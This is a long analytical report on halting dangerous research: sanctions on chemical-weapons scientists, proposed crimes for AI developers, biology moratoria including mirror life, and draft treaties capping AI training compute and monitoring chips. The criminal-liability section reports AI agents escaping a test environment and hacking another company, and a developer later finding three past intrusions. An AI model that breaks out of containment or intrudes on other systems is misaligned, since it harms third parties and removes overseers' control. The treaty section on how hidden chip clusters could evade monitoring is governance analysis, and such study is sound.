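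Governments sometimes sanction such people when they cannot arrest them. On 6 July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russians and two state institutes for their part in developing Novichok nerve agents and epibatidine, a toxin that Britain says killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison in 2024. The UK government's *UK sanctions Russians developing chemical weapons used to kill Alexei Navalny* lists directors, department heads and a chief scientist. On 3 July the European Union had sanctioned six Russians over epibatidine, including a laboratory head, according to the Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1541* (2026).

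These sanctions punish research directly, which none of the courts did. In its announcement, Britain named one man for co-authoring a paper on tests of epibatidine and two others for research on Novichok. It could do this because sanctions do not require a trial or proof beyond reasonable doubt, but someone wrongly listed therefore has fewer protections than a defendant. The penalties are mild for people who work in Russian military institutes and probably keep no money in London. They make it harder to travel or work with foreign colleagues, so they may matter more to a young chemist choosing an employer. One of the seven is a director at an institute that Britain had already sanctioned in October 2020, but there is no public information on how much of the work came after that date.

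### Crimes that would cover AI

In *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Émile Torres proposes a new crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity. Torres argues that omnicide differs from genocide and crimes against humanity and needs its own convention, because new dual-use technologies could soon let many governments and private groups cause human extinction on their own. No court would remain to try a completed omnicide, so in practice the law would have to punish attempts and preparations.

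The political theorist Catriona McKinnon had proposed a broader crime, postericide, in 2017. It covers intentional or reckless conduct that is fit to bring about human extinction, whether or not extinction follows. Hardly any AI developer wants to kill everyone, so omnicide would apply to almost none of them, but a prosecutor could at least argue that some are reckless.

In *Holly's basilisk*, the campaigner Elmore predicts trials even without a new convention. If an AI disaster kills many people but society survives, she expects the public to demand prison for those responsible. She expects developers to say that they broke no law, and replies that defendants at Nuremberg said the same. She also expects them to plead that competition forced them to go on, since a rival would have built the same systems. She compares this to the plea of following orders, and wants people who work on advanced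 AI to consider now how it would sound in front of the victims.

Lawyers have made more limited proposals. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) starts from a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. A person who did that would have committed several crimes. But American and English law normally hold a company guilty only through a person who acted with a guilty mind, and in this case there may have been no such person.

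Slabe therefore proposes an offence of failing to prevent harm, modelled on a British law about corporate fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. Internal use would count as deployment. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating a company's AI like an employee. Slabe prefers the new offence because, under Diamantis's rule, the quality of the company's safeguards would not affect its guilt. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, would use civil claims to make developers pay for any damage, however careful they had been.

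In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose extending the rule that commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes to armies that use AI to choose targets. They would treat the software as a "digital subordinate" and count developers among the possible commanders. The rule is a poor fit for a developer who sold the software a year earlier and has no say in how officers use it. They also suggest accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely, which is closer to the law under which van Anraat was convicted.

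### Prior law, state of mind and jurisdiction

Elmore is right that the Nuremberg judges overrode the objection about retroactive law, but they did so mainly for the crime of starting a war, and in an occupied country. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, and the statute of the International Criminal Court has a similar rule. After a disaster, American prosecutors would have to charge AI developers with crimes that already existed, such as manslaughter or reckless endangerment. Florida's attorney general has already opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged role in a university shooting. If legislators want a more specific crime to apply, they need to create it before the disaster.

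Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Knowledge might be easy to prove, since the heads of several AI companies have said publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. Proving that the risk was unjustifiable would be harder. A developer could argue that less careful rivals would otherwise have led the field, and that its own work reduced the overall danger. The van Anraat ruling does not exclude this defence, because he helped with plainly criminal attacks, whereas a jury in a recklessness case has to weigh the reasons for taking the risk. If nobody had yet died, the prosecution would also have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the danger was real, while experts gave the jury very different estimates of it.

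The offence Slabe proposes would not require proof of intent, but a court would still have to decide which precautions were reasonable. If the court judged them by usual industry practice, companies that were all equally careless could all avoid conviction.

Jurisdiction is less of a problem for national crimes than for international ones. The leading AI companies are in the United States and China, and either country could prosecute its own companies. Neither country belongs to the International Criminal Court, which tries only people, not companies. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges. A convention on omnicide would face the same difficulty, because a government that considered advanced AI vital to its security would be unlikely to hand over the people building it.

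### Stopping or concealing

The threat of prosecution gives people a reason not to commit a crime. But people who have already committed one can still be prosecuted after they stop, and admitting it makes a conviction more likely. In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric finds that the prospect of an international trial discourages political leaders from committing atrocities, but makes those who have already committed them more likely to fight on, because they can no longer retire safely abroad.

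Weapons scientists have responded similarly to offers of protection. The members of Japan's Unit 731 hid their experiments on people until American officials assured them they would not be tried. In South Africa, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission could grant amnesty in return for full disclosure. According to Daily Maverick, scientists from Project Coast told the commission about work on an anti-fertility vaccine, which they believed was meant to be given to black women without the women's knowledge. Basson also testified, but he never applied for amnesty.

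The evidence in a prosecution of an AI company would consist largely of the company's own records. A memo warning of danger is useful for safety, but it also helps prove recklessness. After the Hugging Face attack, another AI company, Anthropic, reviewed its past tests and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed before, according to Slabe. If each intrusion could have led to a criminal charge, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against the review. Slabe's proposal partly addresses this problem, because a company that had not looked for problems would struggle to prove it had been careful. Legislators could go further by reducing penalties for companies that disclose problems promptly and making concealment a separate crime.

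Elmore's prediction includes no such bargain, but a reader commenting on her essay wrote that if developers stop soon enough, they will be hailed as heroes and never face trial for the risks they took. That gives developers a better reason to stop, but nobody can promise it on behalf of future prosecutors.

### Punishing harm or banning research

Under Slabe's proposal, or Scharf and Bazzy's, a company could do dangerous research for years and commit no crime as long as nothing went wrong. This approach is defensible if accidents start small and companies learn from them, but it is a poor way to prevent a first accident so severe that no one could learn from it. Postericide could apply before any harm occurred, but only if prosecutors could prove that the work was capable of causing extinction.

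A ban on the research itself would make a simple act illegal, such as training an AI system above a certain size without a licence. Prosecutors would not have to show that the system was dangerous or that anyone had been reckless. Courts could convict Khan's suppliers for similar reasons, because exporting controlled equipment without permission was illegal whether or not Libya ever built a bomb. But such a law punishes people who have hurt nobody, so its fairness depends on where legislators set the limit, and they have to set it while experts still disagree about where the danger begins. The law also would not stop a government that wanted the research done, because the government could grant the licence.

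## Moratoria and funding bans on biological research

Since 1974, biologists and the governments that fund them have halted several kinds of research before it harmed anyone, mostly without a treaty or a criminal law. Military secrecy makes weapons bans harder to verify, but this research was civilian and scientists published most of it. These cases therefore test how far restraint can go when there is little such secrecy.

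### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or DNA from animal viruses. The signatories feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. They had no power to enforce the request, and some of them had wanted to do such experiments themselves.

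In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions that increased with the estimated danger. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. The organisers kept biological warfare off the agenda.

In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines that applied only to institutions it funded. Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none. Britain went further in 1978 and legally required all laboratories, including those run by companies, to notify its safety inspectors.

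Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. That seems true of the laboratories he could see, but the Soviet Union was setting up its secret biological weapons organisation in those years. Researchers are known to have broken the guidelines that followed a few times. In 1977 a San Francisco laboratory that was racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval, and the NIH took away some of his funding.

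The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or allowed them with minimal precautions. Tests had suggested that the usual laboratory bacteria survived poorly outside the lab. The work had also become valuable. In 1978 the new company Genentech and its academic partners made human insulin in bacteria, using synthetic genes, which the guidelines did not yet cover.

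Some of the rules have lasted much longer. NIH's guidelines still require special approval for cloning the genes of the deadliest toxins, work that the 1974 letter asked scientists to postpone. In August 2026, after nearly 50 years, NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with rules that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026) describes both as conditions of its funding, so the new rules would still not apply to a company that takes no NIH money.

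### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. They wanted to know whether the virus might acquire this ability naturally. Critics feared an accident, or that someone would copy the work. Research that gives an organism a new or stronger ability is called gain-of-function research, though most of it does not involve making diseases worse.

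Thirty-nine flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012. They extended it until January 2013, and new American rules followed the next month (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). The government had already issued a general policy in March 2012 that let it classify worrying research or stop funding it (FAS 2012). The 2013 rules added requirements for funding work on H5N1 and 14 other agents. Some advocates of tighter control were still dissatisfied (Malakoff and Enserink 2013, *New U.S. Rules Increase Oversight of H5N1 Studies, Other Risky Science*).

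In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories that year, the Obama administration stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the health department issued rules for deciding which experiments to fund. Lynn Klotz and Greg Koblentz, two advisers to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, thought the rules' principles were reasonable but the review process was too weak. Over the next few years the department's reviewers examined only a handful of projects.

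The scope of the funding pause depended on definitions. In 2016 NIH officials decided that it did not cover a grant for research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, as long as the researchers stopped and reported if an altered virus grew much better than the original. NIH later accused the American group that held the grant, EcoHealth Alliance, of reporting such a result late, which the group denied. The viruses in the study were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), but the episode made the earlier oversight look careless. The 2024 rules covered more studies than before, though fewer than many scientists had feared.

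The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline, as Reason (2025) reported, and the delay eventually exceeded ten months. Meanwhile, the NIH suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis.

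The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal money for research on a biological agent if the work meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment, and it must be capable of "significant negative societal consequences", which can include economic damage. Research that might meet this definition can still receive money after a single national review body has examined it and the researchers have changed the experiments to avoid those outcomes. The policy also bans federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern".

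A researcher who comes across a forbidden result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, institutions must also certify their compliance, and a false statement could expose them to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

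Much of this system was still unfinished in early October 2026, and agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance. In July, NIH told scientists in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects it had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements.

Specialists disagree about what the policy will stop. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks it could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist, believes the government means to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology expects the ban to make the country less able to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of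 foreign collaboration*). But in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson welcomes the broad wording because no list of experiments could anticipate everything scientists might try.

Both sides have a point about the wording, because a list leaves out whatever its drafters did not foresee, while a general definition lets each official decide how much risk is "substantial". Under the policy, reviewers should also weigh a project's possible medical benefits, so two careful reviewers could classify the same experiment differently.

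### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Living things use almost exclusively one form of each. Their DNA is right-handed, and their proteins are made of left-handed building blocks. Chemists can already make mirror-image DNA and proteins, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of mirror-image molecules.

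In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create mirror life, according to HuffPost Greece's *«Mirror Life»*. Immune systems and the natural enemies of bacteria recognise molecules by their shape, so a mirror bacterium might evade both and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists published their warning in *Science* with a 299-page technical report. They thought building such an organism would take at least a decade, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

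Several of the scientists who warned against making mirror bacteria had previously wanted to make them. In 2018 the US National Science Foundation invited synthetic biologists to a workshop, where mirror cells came up as a goal. DeMarco's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* quotes John Glass, who was there, as recalling that of the 80 or 90 people in the room "not one of us thought this was a bad idea". The next year the foundation awarded $4 million to a project to make mirror cells. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that researchers have since scaled back or abandoned this and similar projects, and that those who gave the warning know of nobody now trying to make mirror bacteria.

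Support for a halt has spread, but supporters ask for different things. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Participants at a 2025 conference marking the anniversary of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. Researchers at the Institut Pasteur in Paris called for international action, according to Euro2day's *Βακτήρια-καθρέφτες απειλούν να εξαφανίσουν τη ζωή στη Γη*, a Greek account of a *Financial Times* report. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board advised countries to agree on safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible.

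Few of these supporters want to halt all mirror chemistry. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A note of an expert meeting published by the UK government (2025) therefore distinguishes individual molecules from anything that can reproduce, and warns that a ban on everything called "mirror life" could stop beneficial work.

A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that builds proteins in a cell, is the hardest case between the two. It would make mirror drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, would rather nobody built one, but told Ireland he could accept one if nobody put it into a cell.

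Researchers have also questioned the evidence. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but it is less certain that the bacteria would escape the immune system. Some of the sugars that immune systems use to recognise intruders already vary in handedness between species. Fady wants funders to support tests of how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. The uncertainty is a good reason to do these tests, but not to build the organism, because the tests don't require it.

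Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a research institute, argues that those who think it is too early to make rules should specify what would show that the time had come. A RAND strategy summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that there may be no usable warning, because the first successful experiment could also be when containment fails.

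By October 2026 no international agreement restricted research on mirror life. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover a mirror organism made as a weapon, but not research on one. Several American private funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. The American policy of July 2026 goes further and bars federal money for such work, because a footnote counts the "creation of mirror organisms" as dangerous gain-of-function research. The footnote does not mention ribosomes or other parts, so the review body may have to decide whether the ban covers them.

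UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has taken a less restrictive approach. Its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated in June 2026, lists work towards mirror organisms as an example of risky research, but says that declaring such a risk will not count against an application. According to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*, there is no established mechanism for deciding which mirror research to restrict and which only to monitor.

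### How the controls work and where they fail

Withholding money is the most effective of these controls when research is expensive and one government pays for much of it. DeMarco reports, for example, that mirror life would cost an estimated half a billion dollars or so. Few private donors could pay that quietly, but the cost will probably fall. If it halved every three years, it would be about $50 million after a decade, which a rich enthusiast or a medium-sized company could afford.

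The American policy places few restrictions on privately funded research. A university that receives federal life sciences grants must report any dangerous or potentially dangerous work it does with other money. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though refusing may make it ineligible for federal funding later. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

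A government also has less influence over research abroad once it stops paying for it. The conditions on the Wuhan grant were weak and the NIH enforced them poorly, but they did require reports. Refusing American money to a dangerous project clearly improves safety if the project ends, but if another government pays instead, the work continues and American officials learn less about it.

Journals act late, because someone has already produced a dangerous result by the time an editor sees it. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of the two bird flu papers. A few months later the board dropped its objection after reviewing revised versions, and both journals published in full. The Dutch government separately made the Dutch researchers apply for an export licence before publishing. Editors can discourage work by saying beforehand that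 they would reject it, but authors can post their papers online themselves. The 2026 policy says only that editors "could consider" stricter review.

Institutional review happens earlier, but the reviewers work for an institution that wants the grant. Under the American policy, the lead scientist first judges whether the research might be dangerous. The national review body may then audit up to a quarter of the projects whose scientists said it was not. This could deter false statements, because the risk of being audited and losing five years of funding is a much more credible threat than a remote chance of prison. However, the policy does not require these audits, and auditors who see only the paperwork may miss what a scientist has left out.

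Peer pressure works best in a small field whose members depend on each other for jobs and collaboration. The flu researchers were able to organise their pause because they could identify most of the laboratories involved. Colleagues have much less influence over someone who works for a military programme or in secret, as He Jiankui did when he edited embryos.

Licensing can bind everyone in a country, whoever funds their work. UKRI's statement cites a British order that forbids anyone to hold certain animal pathogens without a licence, and American rules on the most dangerous germs also cover private laboratories. Both rely on lists, which are unlikely to include an organism nobody has made yet. Licensing in one country also doesn't restrain research in others unless they adopt similar rules.

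### Whether restraint lasts once the work becomes valuable

| Restraint | Who imposed it | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists | Seven months | Safety rules, soon relaxed |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2012 | Scientists | One year | Funding rules |
| Influenza, SARS and MERS, 2014 | US government | About three years | Case-by-case review |
| Dangerous gain-of-function research, 2025 | US government | Still in force | Undecided |
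| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists and some funders | Still in force | Undecided |

One explanation for this record is that scientists and governments hold back only while the work has little immediate value. The NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines as companies began to make useful drugs. It exempted projects from the 2014 pause when officials thought public health needed them, and the 2026 policy allows faster review of research that is needed in an emergency or is "critical to national security". Mirror bacteria have yielded no commercial products, and chemists can already make many mirror molecules without them.

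The 1974 pause is evidence against the strongest version of this view. Joining DNA was the most exciting technique in biology, and a scientist who stopped for seven months risked losing a discovery to a rival. Scientists can evidently give up valuable work briefly if they expect their competitors to stop too and believe the pause will end.

The later relaxation is harder to interpret because the evidence of safety and the profits came in the same years. The agency kept restricting toxin genes while it freed most other work, which shows that it paid some attention to danger. It doesn't show how the agency weighed danger against profit, because hardly any companies were asking to clone those genes.

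The American ban on dangerous gain-of-function research could also count against the view, since many microbiologists think the government is giving up useful knowledge. But the benefits they describe are mostly long-term and go to the public, so no powerful industry loses money from the ban. A better test would be whether the government still refused to fund such experiments if a new epidemic made them look urgently useful.

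Mirror life may eventually provide the clearest test of whether restraint lasts once the research becomes valuable. Suppose mirror bacteria became a cheap way to make an important drug, while scientists still thought them as dangerous as they do now. If companies kept using more expensive chemistry and governments left the restrictions in place, restraint would have held despite a real cost. If funders instead dropped their restrictions without new evidence of safety, that would strongly suggest that the halt had depended on the work's low value.

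## Proposals for a treaty to halt or limit advanced AI

The most detailed proposal for a treaty on advanced AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. Its founder and its president argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) with methods like today's would lead to human extinction. That November, four of their colleagues published a draft treaty to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign it, but want a text to be ready if that changes.

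### What the draft forbids

Each party would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether a system meets that definition, so in practice the draft limits computing, measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

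- Above 10²⁴ operations, the draft bans training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Below 10²², a developer needs no permission.
- For models that already exist, the draft bans further training above 10²³ operations.

Companies had already trained models above the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations when Scher and colleagues proposed it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. The proposal would let people keep using those models. The limit is low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods will produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

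The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This avoids the main difficulty of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), under which inspectors would have to judge what a laboratory's work is for. But the rule also covers a great deal of harmless training, which the draft partly addresses by allowing exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

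An executive council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the system day to day. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits alone, but only for thirty days.

### Chips, research and non-members

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so the draft treaty is designed to control them. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find and list all clusters above this limit.

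On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, the upper limit. At the same rate per chip, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would pass that limit in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 of these chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A determined cheat could therefore break the rule, but the low limit provides some protection, because a run a hundred times larger would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years.

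New AI chips are easier to track because Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. China is building its own supply chain, which makes tracking harder. Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

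Inspectors at the data centres would use cameras and measurements of electricity and network traffic to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing models to run. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

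The draft also restricts research, which most weapons treaties do not. The restrictions cover work that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on training across many small sites and on better AI chips. Parties could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body had prohibited.

Scher and colleagues say they dislike this part of their proposal but consider it necessary. In recent years, better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 unmonitored chips could perform in a week, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

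Governments would be responsible for punishing violations by their own researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, and the parties would protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If one of them pursued superintelligence anyway, members could move from diplomacy and sanctions to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work, which presumably include sabotage and military force. Every member would promise to help with reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not to obstruct them.

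### The precedents it cites

The draft gives a precedent for each article it proposes. The table lists some of them, with what happened to the earlier measure.

| Proposed measure | Precedent | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on a technology nobody has built | Protocol on blinding lasers | Still in force, but covers only use and transfer |
| Numerical limits on training | Washington Naval Treaty, 1974 limit on the size of nuclear tests, START I | Japan left the naval treaty; testing continued below the 1974 limit |
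| Declared chip clusters | Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Members destroyed what they declared; Syria hid weapons |
| Monitoring of chip factories | Monitors at missile factory gates under the INF Treaty | Worked until inspections ended; the treaty ended in 2019 |
| Cameras and sensors in data centres | Nuclear safeguards | Still in use; missed undeclared work in Iraq |
| Searches of suspected sites | Challenge inspections of chemical sites | No requests in the first 25 years |
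| Limits on research | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Asilomar conference of 1975 | The secrecy rules survive; scientists soon relaxed most of the Asilomar rules |

Scher and colleagues claim only that precedents show a measure is feasible, not that it will work. The monitoring precedents are reasonably close, because a data centre, like an enrichment plant, is a large fixed site. The research precedents are much weaker. The 1946 law kept nuclear weapons research secret while the government continued to fund it. Scher and colleagues also cite Project Paperclip, which brought German specialists to the United States, as evidence that a state can control researchers by paying them well. But the United States paid many of them to build rockets, and it was competing with the Soviet Union for the same people. If governments disagreed over AI, they might also bid for each other's researchers.

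### When a halt should end

The draft would keep the halt in place until researchers had a years-long record of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, a problem known as alignment. That might take decades. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this will work, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might already be dangerous.

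In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a conference workshop in Seoul in July, Finke (2026) discusses how governments would agree that it was time to end such a treaty. Finke examined eight treaties or groups of treaties, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover how a dissatisfied country can leave.

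Countries have rarely used these exits. North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and none has left the BWC. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences that the treaty forbade, and it has twice given notice to leave the Paris climate agreement.

Finke assumes a cap on computing like the one in the draft treaty and grades seven kinds of condition for raising it. The criteria include accuracy, meaning how well a condition tracks the real danger, and sovereignty, meaning how much freedom it leaves each state.

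| Condition for relaxing the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
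| Conditions to be set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Progress in safety is the most accurate condition for lifting the cap, but it is harder to verify than most of the others because experts disagree on how much would be enough. A time limit is easy to check, but companies could spend the last years preparing to race as soon as it expired. If the condition were based on incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause them on purpose.

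Finke therefore recommends starting with a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Any country could leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider catching up. The fastest builders have taken about four months to complete a leading data centre.

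The two proposals differ most in what happens if the great powers disagree. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could block a relaxation, so the halt would continue unless one of them withdrew. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume could refuse every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Governments would find Finke's plan easier to sign, but developers would have good reason to expect the cap to end after five years. Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length might reduce the danger substantially but still be too short.

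### Milder proposals

Some proposals aim to keep dangerous AI from everyone except the leading countries, which could continue developing advanced AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft, and stop terrorists from using AI to make weapons. It relies on deterrence among the great powers, each of which would threaten to sabotage a rival project that seemed close to a decisive advantage. Governments could also agree on limits to how AI is used, such as a promise not to let AI agents attack hospitals or nuclear command systems.

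The leaders in AI would give up much less under a non-proliferation regime than under a halt, and both Washington and Beijing have an interest in such a regime. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that talks with China could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. But a non-proliferation regime would not prevent an accident at a leading company. It would also have to control model weights, which are far easier to copy than enriched uranium and cannot be taken back once a developer publishes them.

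Other proposals cover only military uses. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi discussed a broader rule in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

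No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even a written rule would be hard to check, because outsiders cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's recommendations. Like the Geneva Protocol, the rule would restrict use but not research.

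A third approach is for companies to slow down together without stopping. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace, but were concerned about whether an international agreement was feasible. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and then seeking global cooperation. The news agency ANI reports that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

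Evaluators inside the companies would help each company know what the others were doing. Flu researchers managed a year's pause in 2012 partly because they could identify most of the laboratories involved, and AI likewise has few leading companies. But the flu researchers were not giving up billions of dollars in revenue, and an agreement among competitors to slow down might break competition law unless a government approved it.

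### How AI compares with earlier targets

A 2026 article on the defence website *War on the Rocks* argued that AI negotiators can borrow methods from earlier arms control treaties, such as declarations, seals and cameras, but cannot assume that governments will want to limit AI for the same reasons they limited missiles. Röhrlich's point that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on supports similar caution.

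The choke point is the strongest part of the comparison, because advanced chips come from fewer suppliers than the ingredients of nerve gas or the equipment for growing bacteria. The largest data centres can also be identified by their size and electricity use. But in counting chips, as in counting plutonium, a small percentage error can hide a significant quantity. If a country had a million H100s and inspectors lost track of 1%, the missing 10,000 could be used to exceed the draft's upper limit in little more than a day. How serious that would be depends heavily on whether the dangerous level is close to that limit or far above it.

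The small number of leading developers also helps. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate Finke cites, and other countries are further behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would delay advanced AI by only about six months, while a pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. The two governments could therefore begin a halt, but they would need the rest of the world to join to maintain it for decades.

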